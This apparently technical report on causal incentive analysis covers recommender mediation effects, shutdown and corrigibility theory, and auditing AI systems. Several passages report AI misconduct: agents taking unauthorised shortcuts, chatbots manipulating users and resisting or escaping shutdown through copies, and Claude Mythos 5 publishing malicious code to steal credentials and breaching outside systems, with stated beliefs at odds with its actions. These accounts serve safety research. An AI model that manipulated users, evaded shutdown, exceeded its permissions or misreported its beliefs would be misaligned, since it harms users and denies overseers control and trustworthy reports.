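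A worse failure occurs when the posts change the opinions of one group of users, but opinion affects the clicks of another. In the original recommender, polarising posts change the opinions of the 70% of users with $N$ between 2 and 8. Suppose that an extreme opinion adds no clicks for these users but adds 10 for the other 30%. The average effect of opinion on clicks is still +3, and the product is still 2.1. But the change in opinion doesn't lead any user to click more, so the true indirect effect is zero.

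*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) proves that a popular measure from medical statistics can be non-zero even when no individual has an indirect effect. The measure avoids cross-world quantities by giving each person an intermediate value drawn at random from the group's distribution. According to *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024), it must equal the natural effect when cross-world independence holds. The flaw can arise when the treatment itself alters a trait that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome. If the trait exists before treatment and has been recorded, the analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the effect separately for each level of the trait.

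Defenders of the measure had replied that it would be extremely unusual for the two groups not to overlap at all. Miles answers that the measure can have the wrong sign even with some overlap. The product can also have the wrong sign. If an extreme opinion reduces clicks by one for each swayed user and increases them by 10 for each of the others, its average effect is +2.3 and the product is about +1.6, while the true indirect effect is −0.7. This seems a realistic problem for recommenders, since people with firm opinions may be hard to sway and also respond more strongly to political content.

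An experimenter can check the product by holding the intermediate variable constant and measuring the direct effect, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* explains. In the example where swayed users' clicks don't respond to opinion, polarising posts average 4 clicks and calm posts 3, so the total effect is 1. The effect is still 1 when opinion is held constant, so the effect through opinion is zero, not the 2.1 that the product gives.

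Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect can also mislead. If posts and opinion interact as in the last formula, and 30% of users are extreme whatever they see, the total effect is 1.9 and the direct effect with everyone moderate is 1. Subtraction then gives an indirect effect of 0.9, although the posts change nobody's opinion. If the product and the difference disagree, either the posts and opinion interact or the two effects fall on different users, and the designer should not rely on either number.

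Sometimes designers can avoid the problem by splitting the posts into parts. Suppose a sensational thumbnail earns the extra click and the text underneath changes opinions. A trial could then show sensational thumbnails above calm text, and if each part has only that effect, users should average 3.3 clicks. Nabi and Benkeser call such effects "separable". This approach requires a believable account of which part does what, which is easier to give for an engineered vaccine than for a political post.

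### Running the test

To estimate the effect on opinion, the platform freezes the trained policy, chooses a baseline such as calm posts, and randomly assigns users to one of the two. Each user should stay on the same policy for the whole test, because today's posts affect what the recommender shows tomorrow. If users talk to one another, the platform may have to assign whole communities. A second experiment has to change opinions by some other means, such as a discussion programme, and record clicks. The two experiments can't be combined because, as Miles points out, an experimenter who sets the intermediate variable can no longer see how the treatment affects it.

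With 100 users in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on opinion is

$$0.7\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}\approx0.7\pm0.1.$$

If the second experiment finds an effect on clicks of $3\pm0.6$, the product is roughly $2.1\pm0.5$. Detecting small effects requires far more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of extreme users, the platform would need about 15,000 users in each arm. On a service with 100 million users, that rise would mean a million more extreme users.

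Measurement error shrinks the estimate. If the survey records one in ten extreme users as moderate and one in ten moderate users as extreme, an effect of 0.7 is measured as 0.56. Dropout can inflate the estimate. If every user who stayed moderate after seeing polarising posts quit before the survey, all the remaining users in that arm would be extreme, and the measured effect would be 0.9. The platform therefore has to follow up everyone it assigned, including those who left.

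*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a similar protocol for the reverse question of how an agent responds when someone changes its incentives. It changes one incentive at a time, typically by 25%, assigns tasks at random within groups of similar complexity and value, and reports a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the data. It recommends dropping an incentive if the interval includes zero. That rule would be dangerous in a safety test, where a small sample can easily produce an interval that includes zero. To argue that a recommender doesn't influence opinions, designers need an interval that falls entirely within a range they consider harmless.

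Even when the average effect is precisely estimated at zero, individual users may still be affected. In the earlier example, 30% of users become extreme after either kind of post, so the average effect is zero, but anywhere from 0% to 60% of users could hold a different opinion depending on which post they saw. Analysing subgroups can reveal some of this variation. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) estimates indirect effects within groups of people who share recorded traits and compares them. This helps only if a recorded trait predicts which way a user will move. Splitting 100 users per arm into four equal groups also doubles each margin of error, from about 0.1 to 0.2, and someone who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm.

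Delayed effects are easy to miss. Suppose polarising posts make 2% of the remaining moderate users extreme each day, calm posts make 0.2% extreme, and nobody changes back. After one day, the share who have become extreme differs by 1.8 percentage points between the two groups, which a trial with 100 users per group could not distinguish from zero. After 60 days, the difference is 59 points. Over long periods, measuring the policy's total effect on opinion is also safer than tracing its effects along separate causal paths. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) notes that several causal models can fit the same observations of a sequential problem and still give different counterfactuals.

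### An experiment on language-model agents

Experimenters can also alter the environment so that an influence stops being useful, and see whether the agent still exerts it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this with ten language models on seven office-style computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to deal with a budget shortfall that threatened a cloud service, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran each model three times on each of eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the files and services, so the results did not depend on what the models said about their reasons.

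The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. These comparisons each changed one feature of the environment, with 210 runs per version:

| Change to the environment | Change in shortcut use, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describing the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

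The change in the last row comes closest to a test for a control incentive. It removes the diagram's arrow from the shortcut's result to success at the task but leaves the shortcut available. Use of the shortcut fell from about 8% of runs to about 0.5%, so the agents had mostly been taking it because it helped them succeed at the task. Kenton and colleagues' test for decisions and utilities is similar but requires retraining after each change, whereas these agents could learn about the change from files and tools while they worked.

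Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases and used shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. Runs of the same task resemble one another, so treating all runs as independent would overstate the precision of this difference, giving an interval of about 11 to 19 points. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead, the interval was 5.2 to 26.6 points.

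The experiment had no live users, so nothing in it corresponds to the recommender's +0.7 effect on opinion. The researchers also tested whether the shortcut's usefulness mattered only where the agents were allowed to take it. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the agents took a useful shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, so making it useless could have lowered the rate by at most two percentage points.

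## A worked case: an agent that can be shut down

An agent with an off switch must not interfere with a person's request to stop, and it must stop when the person asks. Removing the agent's control incentive on the request helps with at most the first requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what else the agent needs.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. Let $L=1$ if the user benefits from talking and $L=0$ if the user would be better off stopping, with equal chance. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user ($M=1$) or not ($M=0$). The user then asks it to continue ($H=1$) or to shut down ($H=0$). Finally, the chatbot chooses whether to keep running ($O=1$) or stop ($O=0$). The functions are

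$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L-1),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Without manipulation, users ask for what they need, and with it they ask for the opposite. A continued conversation is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who doesn't, while shutdown is worth 0.

| First decision | Second decision | Who gets a conversation | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
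| Don't manipulate | Obey | Users who benefit | +1/2 |
| Manipulate | Obey | Users who don't | −1/2 |
| Don't manipulate | Do the opposite | Users who don't | −1/2 |
| Manipulate | Do the opposite | Users who benefit | +1/2 |
| Either | Never shut down | Everyone | 0 |

### Response incentives

Obedience requires the chatbot's second decision to depend on the request. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, a policy "responds" to a variable $X$ if some intervention $do(X=x)$ would change the decision for at least one setting of the noise:

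$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. Carey and colleagues state the graphical criterion as three conditions. A diagram with one decision permits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if there is an observation $W$ such that:

- a directed path leads from $X$ to $W$, or $W$ is $X$ itself;
- a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node;
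- according to the diagram, $W$ can still carry information about that utility once the agent knows its own decision and its other observations.

The criterion is sound because some optimal policy ignores every observation that fails the third condition. If removing the information links from those observations leaves no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ cannot change what that policy does, so not every optimal policy responds to $X$.

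Designers want a response incentive for an off switch, but in other cases they sometimes want to remove one. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, so the predictor can have a response incentive on race even though it never sees an applicant's race. Gender doesn't affect grades in the diagram, so the predictor has no response incentive on gender.

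A chatbot rewarded for conversation time has no response incentive on the user's request. Its reward depends only on whether it keeps running, so once it knows its own choice, the request carries no further information about the reward. Its best policy is never to shut down. If its reward were the user's utility, the request would be informative, because it reveals $L$. Every optimal policy would then respond to the request, but this is not the same as an incentive to obey, since one of those policies manipulates the user and does the opposite of what the user asks.

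### Indifference to the request

Suppose designers build obedience into the chatbot and reward it with 1 point for each conversation that continues, and suppose only 30% of users benefit from talking. The chatbot averages 0.7 points if it manipulates users and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it has a control incentive on the request.

The designers could remove this incentive by giving the chatbot 1 point for shutting down as well. It would then earn 1 point whatever the user asked, so it would have no reason either to change the request or to leave it alone. Both policies would be optimal, although users average +0.3 if the chatbot doesn't manipulate them and −0.7 if it does. If the manipulative messages earned even 0.01 points for some unrelated reason, the chatbot would send them. This is the same failure as in the short-horizon recommender, whose influence on opinion was a side effect.

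### Three conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt's general shutdown problem has two decisions, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and a directed path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U,$$

possibly with other variables in between. $S=0$ means that the agent and any other agents it has created have all shut down. Separating $S$ from the decision to obey allows for an agent that tries to stop but has already started copies that won't. $U$ is the human's utility, not the agent's reward, and zero is a neutral outcome. A policy is "beneficial" if $\mathbb{E}[U]\geq 0$.

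They prove that a policy is beneficial if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, including under a request imposed by intervention: $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$.
- **Vigilance.** The human always requests shutdown when, given what the human knows, letting the agent proceed is worse on average than shutting it down. The human may also request shutdown at other times.
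- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0$.

The proof takes each possible state $i$ of the human's information in turn.

1. Suppose that in state $i$ proceeding is worse than shutdown. A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Since $S$ is already 0, setting it to 0 changes nothing, and $\mathbb{E}[U\mid i]=\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i]$.
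2. In every other state, proceeding is at least as good as shutdown, so $\mathbb{E}[U\mid i]\geq\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i]$.
3. The human's information comes before the shutdown, so imposing a shutdown doesn't change how likely each state is. Averaging over the states gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\sum_i P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid i]\;\geq\;\sum_i P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i]=\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0,$$

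where the last step is caution.

The argument depends only on what the agent does and how the human reacts, so it doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to lack any particular incentive.

The guarantee fails if any one condition is missing. A chatbot that leaves users alone but does the opposite of what they ask is disobedient, and users average −1/2. Users also average −1/2 with a chatbot that manipulates them and then obeys them, because half of them fail to request a shutdown they need. Without caution, a chatbot could make itself indispensable by moving all of a user's files into its own storage. Talking to it would then give the user −1, but shutting it down would lose the files and give the user −3. A vigilant user has no need to request shutdown, and the chatbot would obey if asked, yet the user ends up at −1.

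### Control and good outcomes

In the original example, the policy of manipulating users and doing the opposite of what they ask earns an average of +1/2, as much as honest obedience. Carey and Everitt call this policy "shutdown aligned" because the chatbot shuts down whenever proceeding would be worse. The policy's success depends on the chatbot being right about its users. If the manipulation stops working, users' requests are accurate again but the chatbot still does the opposite, so the average falls to −1/2, while honest obedience still earns +1/2.

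Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. This property, called non-obstruction, doesn't require caution, so the chatbot that holds the user's files can satisfy it.

The three conditions don't rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human need not shut it down as long as the good outweighs the harm. The conditions therefore fall short of "corrigibility", which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015 as tolerating correction, not trying to manipulate or deceive the programmers, and keeping the means of correction working. The conditions are easier to test than corrigibility because they refer to the agent's behaviour,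 not to what it is trying to do.

### Three ways to train for shutdown

**Utility indifference** pays the agent compensation when it receives a shutdown request. Let $R^N$ be the reward for its normal task and $R^S$ a reward for shutting down when asked. The agent maximises the average of

$$H R^N+(1-H)(R^S+f), \qquad f=\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]-\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H=0].$$

(The printed algorithm has $R^N$ in place of $R^S$ inside the bracket, which must be a slip.) The average is $\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]$, whatever the probability of a request. The agent therefore makes its first decision as if nobody will ever ask it to stop, and it has no reason to prepare for shutdown.

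Suppose the chatbot earns 1 point for a conversation and can also start a copy of itself in another window. The copy earns another 0.5 points but cannot be shut down, and the designers have set a penalty of 10 points for still running after a shutdown request. The compensation cancels the penalty, so the chatbot starts the copy because it scores 1.5 with the copy and 1 without it.

**Causal indifference** imposes each request by intervention and adds the results:

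$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

This is a path-specific objective that ignores the agent's influence on the request. The agent now has to do well in both cases. Starting the copy scores $1.5-10=-8.5$, while not starting it scores 1, so the chatbot keeps its ability to shut down. But it scores the same whether or not it manipulates the user. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which manipulation earns a small reward of its own, and the agent chooses it under both indifference methods. Neither method gives the agent a reason to tell users what they need to know.

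In **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** (CIRL), the agent's objective is the human's utility, but the agent isn't told what the human values and has to learn it from what the human does. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot has a positive incentive to let a human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational. The chatbot has this incentive because letting unmanipulated users decide gives an average utility of 1/2, while ignoring users or always shutting down gives 0.

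The incentive to obey weakens when users make mistakes. Suppose 80% of users benefit from talking, and each user independently makes the wrong request with probability $e$. Obeying gives an average reward of $0.8-e$, while never shutting down gives 0.6. If $e$ is above 0.2, a CIRL agent ignores shutdown requests.

Wrong beliefs about users can do more damage. Suppose users are again evenly split and enjoy flattery, which is worth 0.1 to them. The chatbot assigns probability $q$ to flattery reversing their requests and $1-q$ to flattery leaving them accurate. Flattering users and doing the opposite of what they ask then has an expected value of $q-0.4$. Honest obedience is worth 0.5, so the chatbot flatters and disobeys once $q$ exceeds 0.9. If flattery actually has no effect on requests, this policy gives users an average of −0.4. The users' requests cannot correct the error, because the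 chatbot interprets them through its mistaken model. Carey and Everitt use a similar pair of models, with three possible preferences, to show how a CIRL agent can fail.

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Only for requests that actually arise, and only if the first decision always leaves shutdown possible | Assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if an obedient policy exists and the penalty is large enough | Assumed | Assumed |
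| CIRL | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

Carey and Everitt prove only that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under further assumptions. The agent must know the human's values and what the human has observed, and it must control whether it shuts down. The human must also never request an unnecessary shutdown.

Carey and Everitt propose a fourth method, which maximises any given reward subject to all three conditions. It meets the conditions whenever some policy can, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that utility could simply train the agent to maximise it. In practice, designers would need approximations, such as AI advisers who debate a plan in front of the human, or penalties on irreversible effects. They could specify obedience without knowing the human's values, but they would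 still have to define shutdown. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents could achieve nothing.

### Later theoretical work

Researchers have since examined how far the off-switch result depends on what each side knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which gives the AI new reasons to disable its switch, since it may know something the human doesn't. In this game, differences in information affect the incentive in unexpected ways, so giving the human more information may not weaken it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask. Its reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about human values.

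Other researchers look for a better objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes five corrigibility criteria from Soares and colleagues and proves that no single reward function can meet all of them in every environment in a certain class. These environments include an action that shuts the agent down for zero reward and one that rewires its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. The result doesn't rule out a reward function that meets all five criteria in one particular environment.

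*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that the agent can reject updates without penalty, which makes any effort to prevent them wasteful. A small constant bonus for accepting updates then makes the agent prefer to accept them. This would stop the chatbot from taking a wasteful detour to avoid shutdown, but wouldn't by itself discourage manipulation that serves its goal in some other way.

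*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests making shutdown the AI's goal. The designers put a shutdown button outside an inner sandbox, so an AI that can break out will press the button before becoming capable of anything dangerous. The informal proof assumes that capabilities don't jump past this warning stage, that the AI pursues the goal correctly, and that people don't carry on regardless after a shutdown.

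Researchers also disagree about how strongly theory predicts resistance to shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but notes that some natural solutions reject this assumption. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. In recent tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models often avoided shutdown to finish a task, and clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

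## What the analysis can certify

When a company tells a regulator that its recommender has no incentive to change users' opinions, it can support this claim with a proof about a diagram. But the regulator wants to know about the deployed system, and applying the proof to that system requires several premises. Most of the evidence on these premises comes from outside causal incentive analysis.

### What a missing path proves

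Suppose a diagram has no directed path from a decision $D$ through a variable $X$ to any utility node. Then for every set of functions that fits the diagram, every policy, every alternative decision $d$ and every setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise,

$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon).$$

The decision cannot change the modelled utility through $X$. The equation involves no averages, so it holds for each user separately.

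This protects $X$ itself only if the gap lies between the decision and $X$. If the gap lies between $X$ and utility, the decision can still have side effects on $X$, like those of the short-horizon recommender.

A causal model can fit the data well and still omit an arrow that exists. Carey gives two models in which a decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and $W=D$. Utility is $W+D$ in the first and $2D$ in the second, which has no arrow from $W$ to utility. Both models produce the same data under every policy, but only the first has a control incentive on $W$. An experimenter could distinguish them by setting $W$ to 0 while $D$ is 1, which gives a utility of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Evidence that an arrow is absent therefore has to come from interventions like this one or from knowledge of how the system works.

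| Claim | Premises it needs | How to check them | What stays uncertified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system cannot affect $X$ | The deployed system has no path from the decision to $X$ | Inspect code, permissions and network connections; try to reach $X$ from inside | Harm to $X$ from other causes; later changes to the system |
| The objective creates no control incentive on $X$ | No path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility; the utility covers everything training selects for | Trace every input to the reward, including tuning and model selection; set $X$ by experiment and record the reward | Changes to $X$ as a side effect |
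| The trained system will not use $X$ as a means | The premises in the row above; the system pursues the modelled utility in use | Test it where rival goals lead to different actions; examine its internals | Situations unlike the tests |
| $X$ will stay near its baseline | The tested users and period resemble deployment | Run a randomised trial and compare the whole interval with a harmless range | Slow, rare and individual effects |
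| The system will avoid a given action after a known change | It knows the effects of its actions in training, and observers know its utility | Calculate bounds from its past behaviour | Changes that nobody has specified |
| The system honestly reports what it knows about $X$ | Training selects honesty over answers that evaluators would accept | Behavioural tests alone cannot settle this | Questions the evaluators cannot check |

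The second row also depends on whether the analyst treats one action or the whole policy as the decision.

### Is it the deployed system's diagram?

A diagram that is correct when an analyst draws it can become wrong if training changes. Suppose showing polarising posts reduces that day's clicks by one, so that each day's clicks are $2-A_t+3S_t$, and the recommender gets credit only for same-day clicks. Tomorrow's opinion has no path to today's reward, so the recommender shows calm posts, which earn 2 clicks instead of 1. Later, another team switches training to two-day totals, without changing the posts, the users or how the system counts clicks. Polarising posts on the first day now earn $1+4.4=5.4$ clicks and calm posts earn $2+2.3=4.3$, so the retrained recommender polarises.

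*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four more serious incidents, in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

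Anthropic does not describe the incidents with causal diagrams, so reading them this way is an interpretation of its account. In the intended diagram, no arrow left the test environment, so no policy could have affected a stranger's computer. This is the claim in the first row of the table, and the strongest a diagram can support. The error added such an arrow, which created a path to the model's goal. Claude Mythos 5 had read that a user at the fictional company would periodically install a Python package that nobody had yet registered. It published malicious code under that package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to collect the user's credentials. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked credentials that the model then used to enter a real security company's database.

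Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is what the missing path implies. The incidents therefore don't contradict the theorem, because its premise of isolation was false. That premise was also hard to check afterwards. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of tests that had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Testing before release had not revealed the problem, because no exercise had both given mixed signals about whether the environment was real and lacked a solution within the permitted scope.

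Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, the arrow to outside systems belonged in the diagram from the start. The graphical criterion could have shown that an incentive to use those systems was possible, but it could not have certified anything about them.

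### Does the system pursue the modelled utility?

The utility node represents what training rewards, but a trained system may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, using causal influence diagrams. A training environment is ambiguous between two utilities if both have the same optimal policies in every training condition. An agent misgeneralises if it performs optimally in training but, under new conditions, competently pursues a different utility and scores very badly on the original one.

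Suppose the short-horizon recommender trains while polarising posts add a click. Showing them maximises both same-day clicks and the number of extreme users. Later, tastes change and showing them loses a click instead.

| Possible goal | In training: calm | In training: polarising | After the change: calm | After the change: polarising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-day clicks | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
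| Share of extreme users | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A recommender that had learned to seek clicks would switch to calm posts, while one that had learned to seek extreme users would keep polarising, even though it would lose half its clicks. The proof that same-day clicks create no control incentive on opinion is still correct, but it doesn't cover the second recommender, which isn't maximising same-day clicks.

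Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, then the method may return an agent that misgeneralises. They do not show how likely this is. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some solutions than others, and the theorem might not apply to a designer who understood these biases. The practical remedy is to vary training until the rival goals require different actions, though designers can only do this for rival goals they have thought of. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to go for the coin once its position varied.

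A system can also have the intended goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. From those errors, they simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75, because it achieved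 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random towers.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. These models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The finding still matters for safety claims, since a model may fail to act on an incentive simply because it isn't fully goal-directed. A clean test result would then not carry over to a more goal-directed successor with the same diagram. A path's absence from the diagram would still apply to that successor, because it constrains every policy.

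Effort is difficult to separate from ability, because an agent that consistently fails at a task may be pursuing it but unable to do it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal activations. The agent in that study coped well with changes that kept a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence it.

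### Does the system hold a causal model?

If a capable system must learn how its environment works, an auditor might recover the causal graph from the system itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent chooses well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, the causal graph and probabilities of the variables that affect its utility can be recovered from its choices. The recovery is exact for almost all environments if the agent chooses optimally, and if its choices are slightly worse, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

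The proof works by finding where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a system predicts whether a user will hold extreme opinions after seeing polarising posts, and earns one point for each correct answer. An experimenter makes the user moderate with a known probability $q$ before the prediction is scored. An optimal predictor switches its answer from "extreme" to "moderate" when the chance of an extreme opinion falls to one half. If it switches at $q=0.375$, an observer can infer that the original chance was $0.5/0.625=0.8$. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

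Their theorem assumes that the decision affects utility only directly, not by changing the environment. This rules out Markov decision processes and every case in which an agent could have a control incentive on something in its environment, because such an incentive needs a path from the decision through the environment to utility. The theorem therefore applies to a system that predicts opinions but not to a recommender that changes them. Friedl and colleagues report that later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extends it to decisions that act through the environment.

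A second theorem does cover agents that act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can achieve many different goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals. For an agent that can handle sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, they recover the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

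$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To estimate the probability that an action leads to a given state, the auditor offers the agent a choice between two bets on repeated attempts at that action. One pays off if at most $k$ attempts lead to the state, and the other if more than $k$ do. Over 100 attempts with a true probability of 0.8, a good agent changes its bet when $k$ is near 80. With $P=0.8$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.2$, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.06.

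The result requires a finite, fully observed environment whose probabilities stay constant, and every state must be reachable from every other. A recommender that can make moderate users extreme but cannot make them moderate again violates the last condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and to agents that randomise. Randomising agents must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, and the estimates from them are less accurate.

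Agents that optimise only for the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policies of such agents need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Short-sighted training is one of the main ways to remove control incentives on later states, so the method may recover the least information from the systems that designers have made safest in this respect.

Even a successful recovery gives the auditor less than a causal influence diagram. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Their theorem also does not show how an agent uses the information or whether it plans with it. Carey adds that real systems are not fully general, so they may lack such a model, and that their knowledge may be spread across millions of weights. Measuring an incentive's exact strength would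 also require cross-world quantities, which he sees little reason to expect an agent to have learned.

### Can overseers get an honest answer?

The most direct approach is to ask the system what it believes. Friedl and colleagues study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model. An honest answer is not always truthful, meaning correct, because the agent may have poor information.

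Suppose designers train the recommender to report whether each user has become extreme, and check its answers against a survey. Users answer frankly during training, but some extreme users later start to hide their views. An honest recommender would still report these users as extreme, while one that had learned to predict the survey would report them as moderate. Both would have given perfect answers throughout training, so the designers' feedback could not have favoured either.

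If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, the outcome is worse because every agent that optimises their feedback in all conditions simulates them. These impossibility theorems assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which favours the developers. The theorems do not rule out methods that examine an agent's internals.

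Anthropic's investigation shows how unreliable a system's answers can be. In July, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered that conclusion too strong because it relied on what the models had said they believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence out of context, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. When questioned afterward, it acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when told that nobody running the test would read the answer.

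The model's statements about its situation were also a poor guide to its actions. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

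### What past behaviour can rule out

An auditor who cannot read a system's model or trust its answers still has records of what it did. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive what such records imply about behaviour under new conditions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Many internal models may fit the same records, so an observer can rule out an action only if some other action is better under every model that fits.

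Suppose a recommender's utility is 1 if a user returns the next day and 0 otherwise, and a discussion programme is about to make all users moderate. In the records, calm posts left 90% of users moderate and 70% of those returned. Polarising posts left 20% moderate, and 30% of those returned. Users who were extreme in the records might do anything once they become moderate, so their return rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1:

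| Posts | Lowest possible return rate | Highest possible return rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | $0.9\times0.7=0.63$ | $0.63+0.1=0.73$ |
| Polarising | $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ | $0.06+0.8=0.86$ |

The ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot rule out that the recommender would choose polarising posts. If those posts had left 70% of users moderate instead of 20%, their highest possible return rate would be $0.21+0.3=0.51$. This is below 0.63, so the auditor could be sure the recommender would avoid them. Recorded behaviour is most informative about a new situation when the records contain many cases like it.

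Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent knows its environment has changed but nobody has specified how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any action. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities, as does partial knowledge of the new environment, such as how common high blood pressure is among a medical system's new patients.

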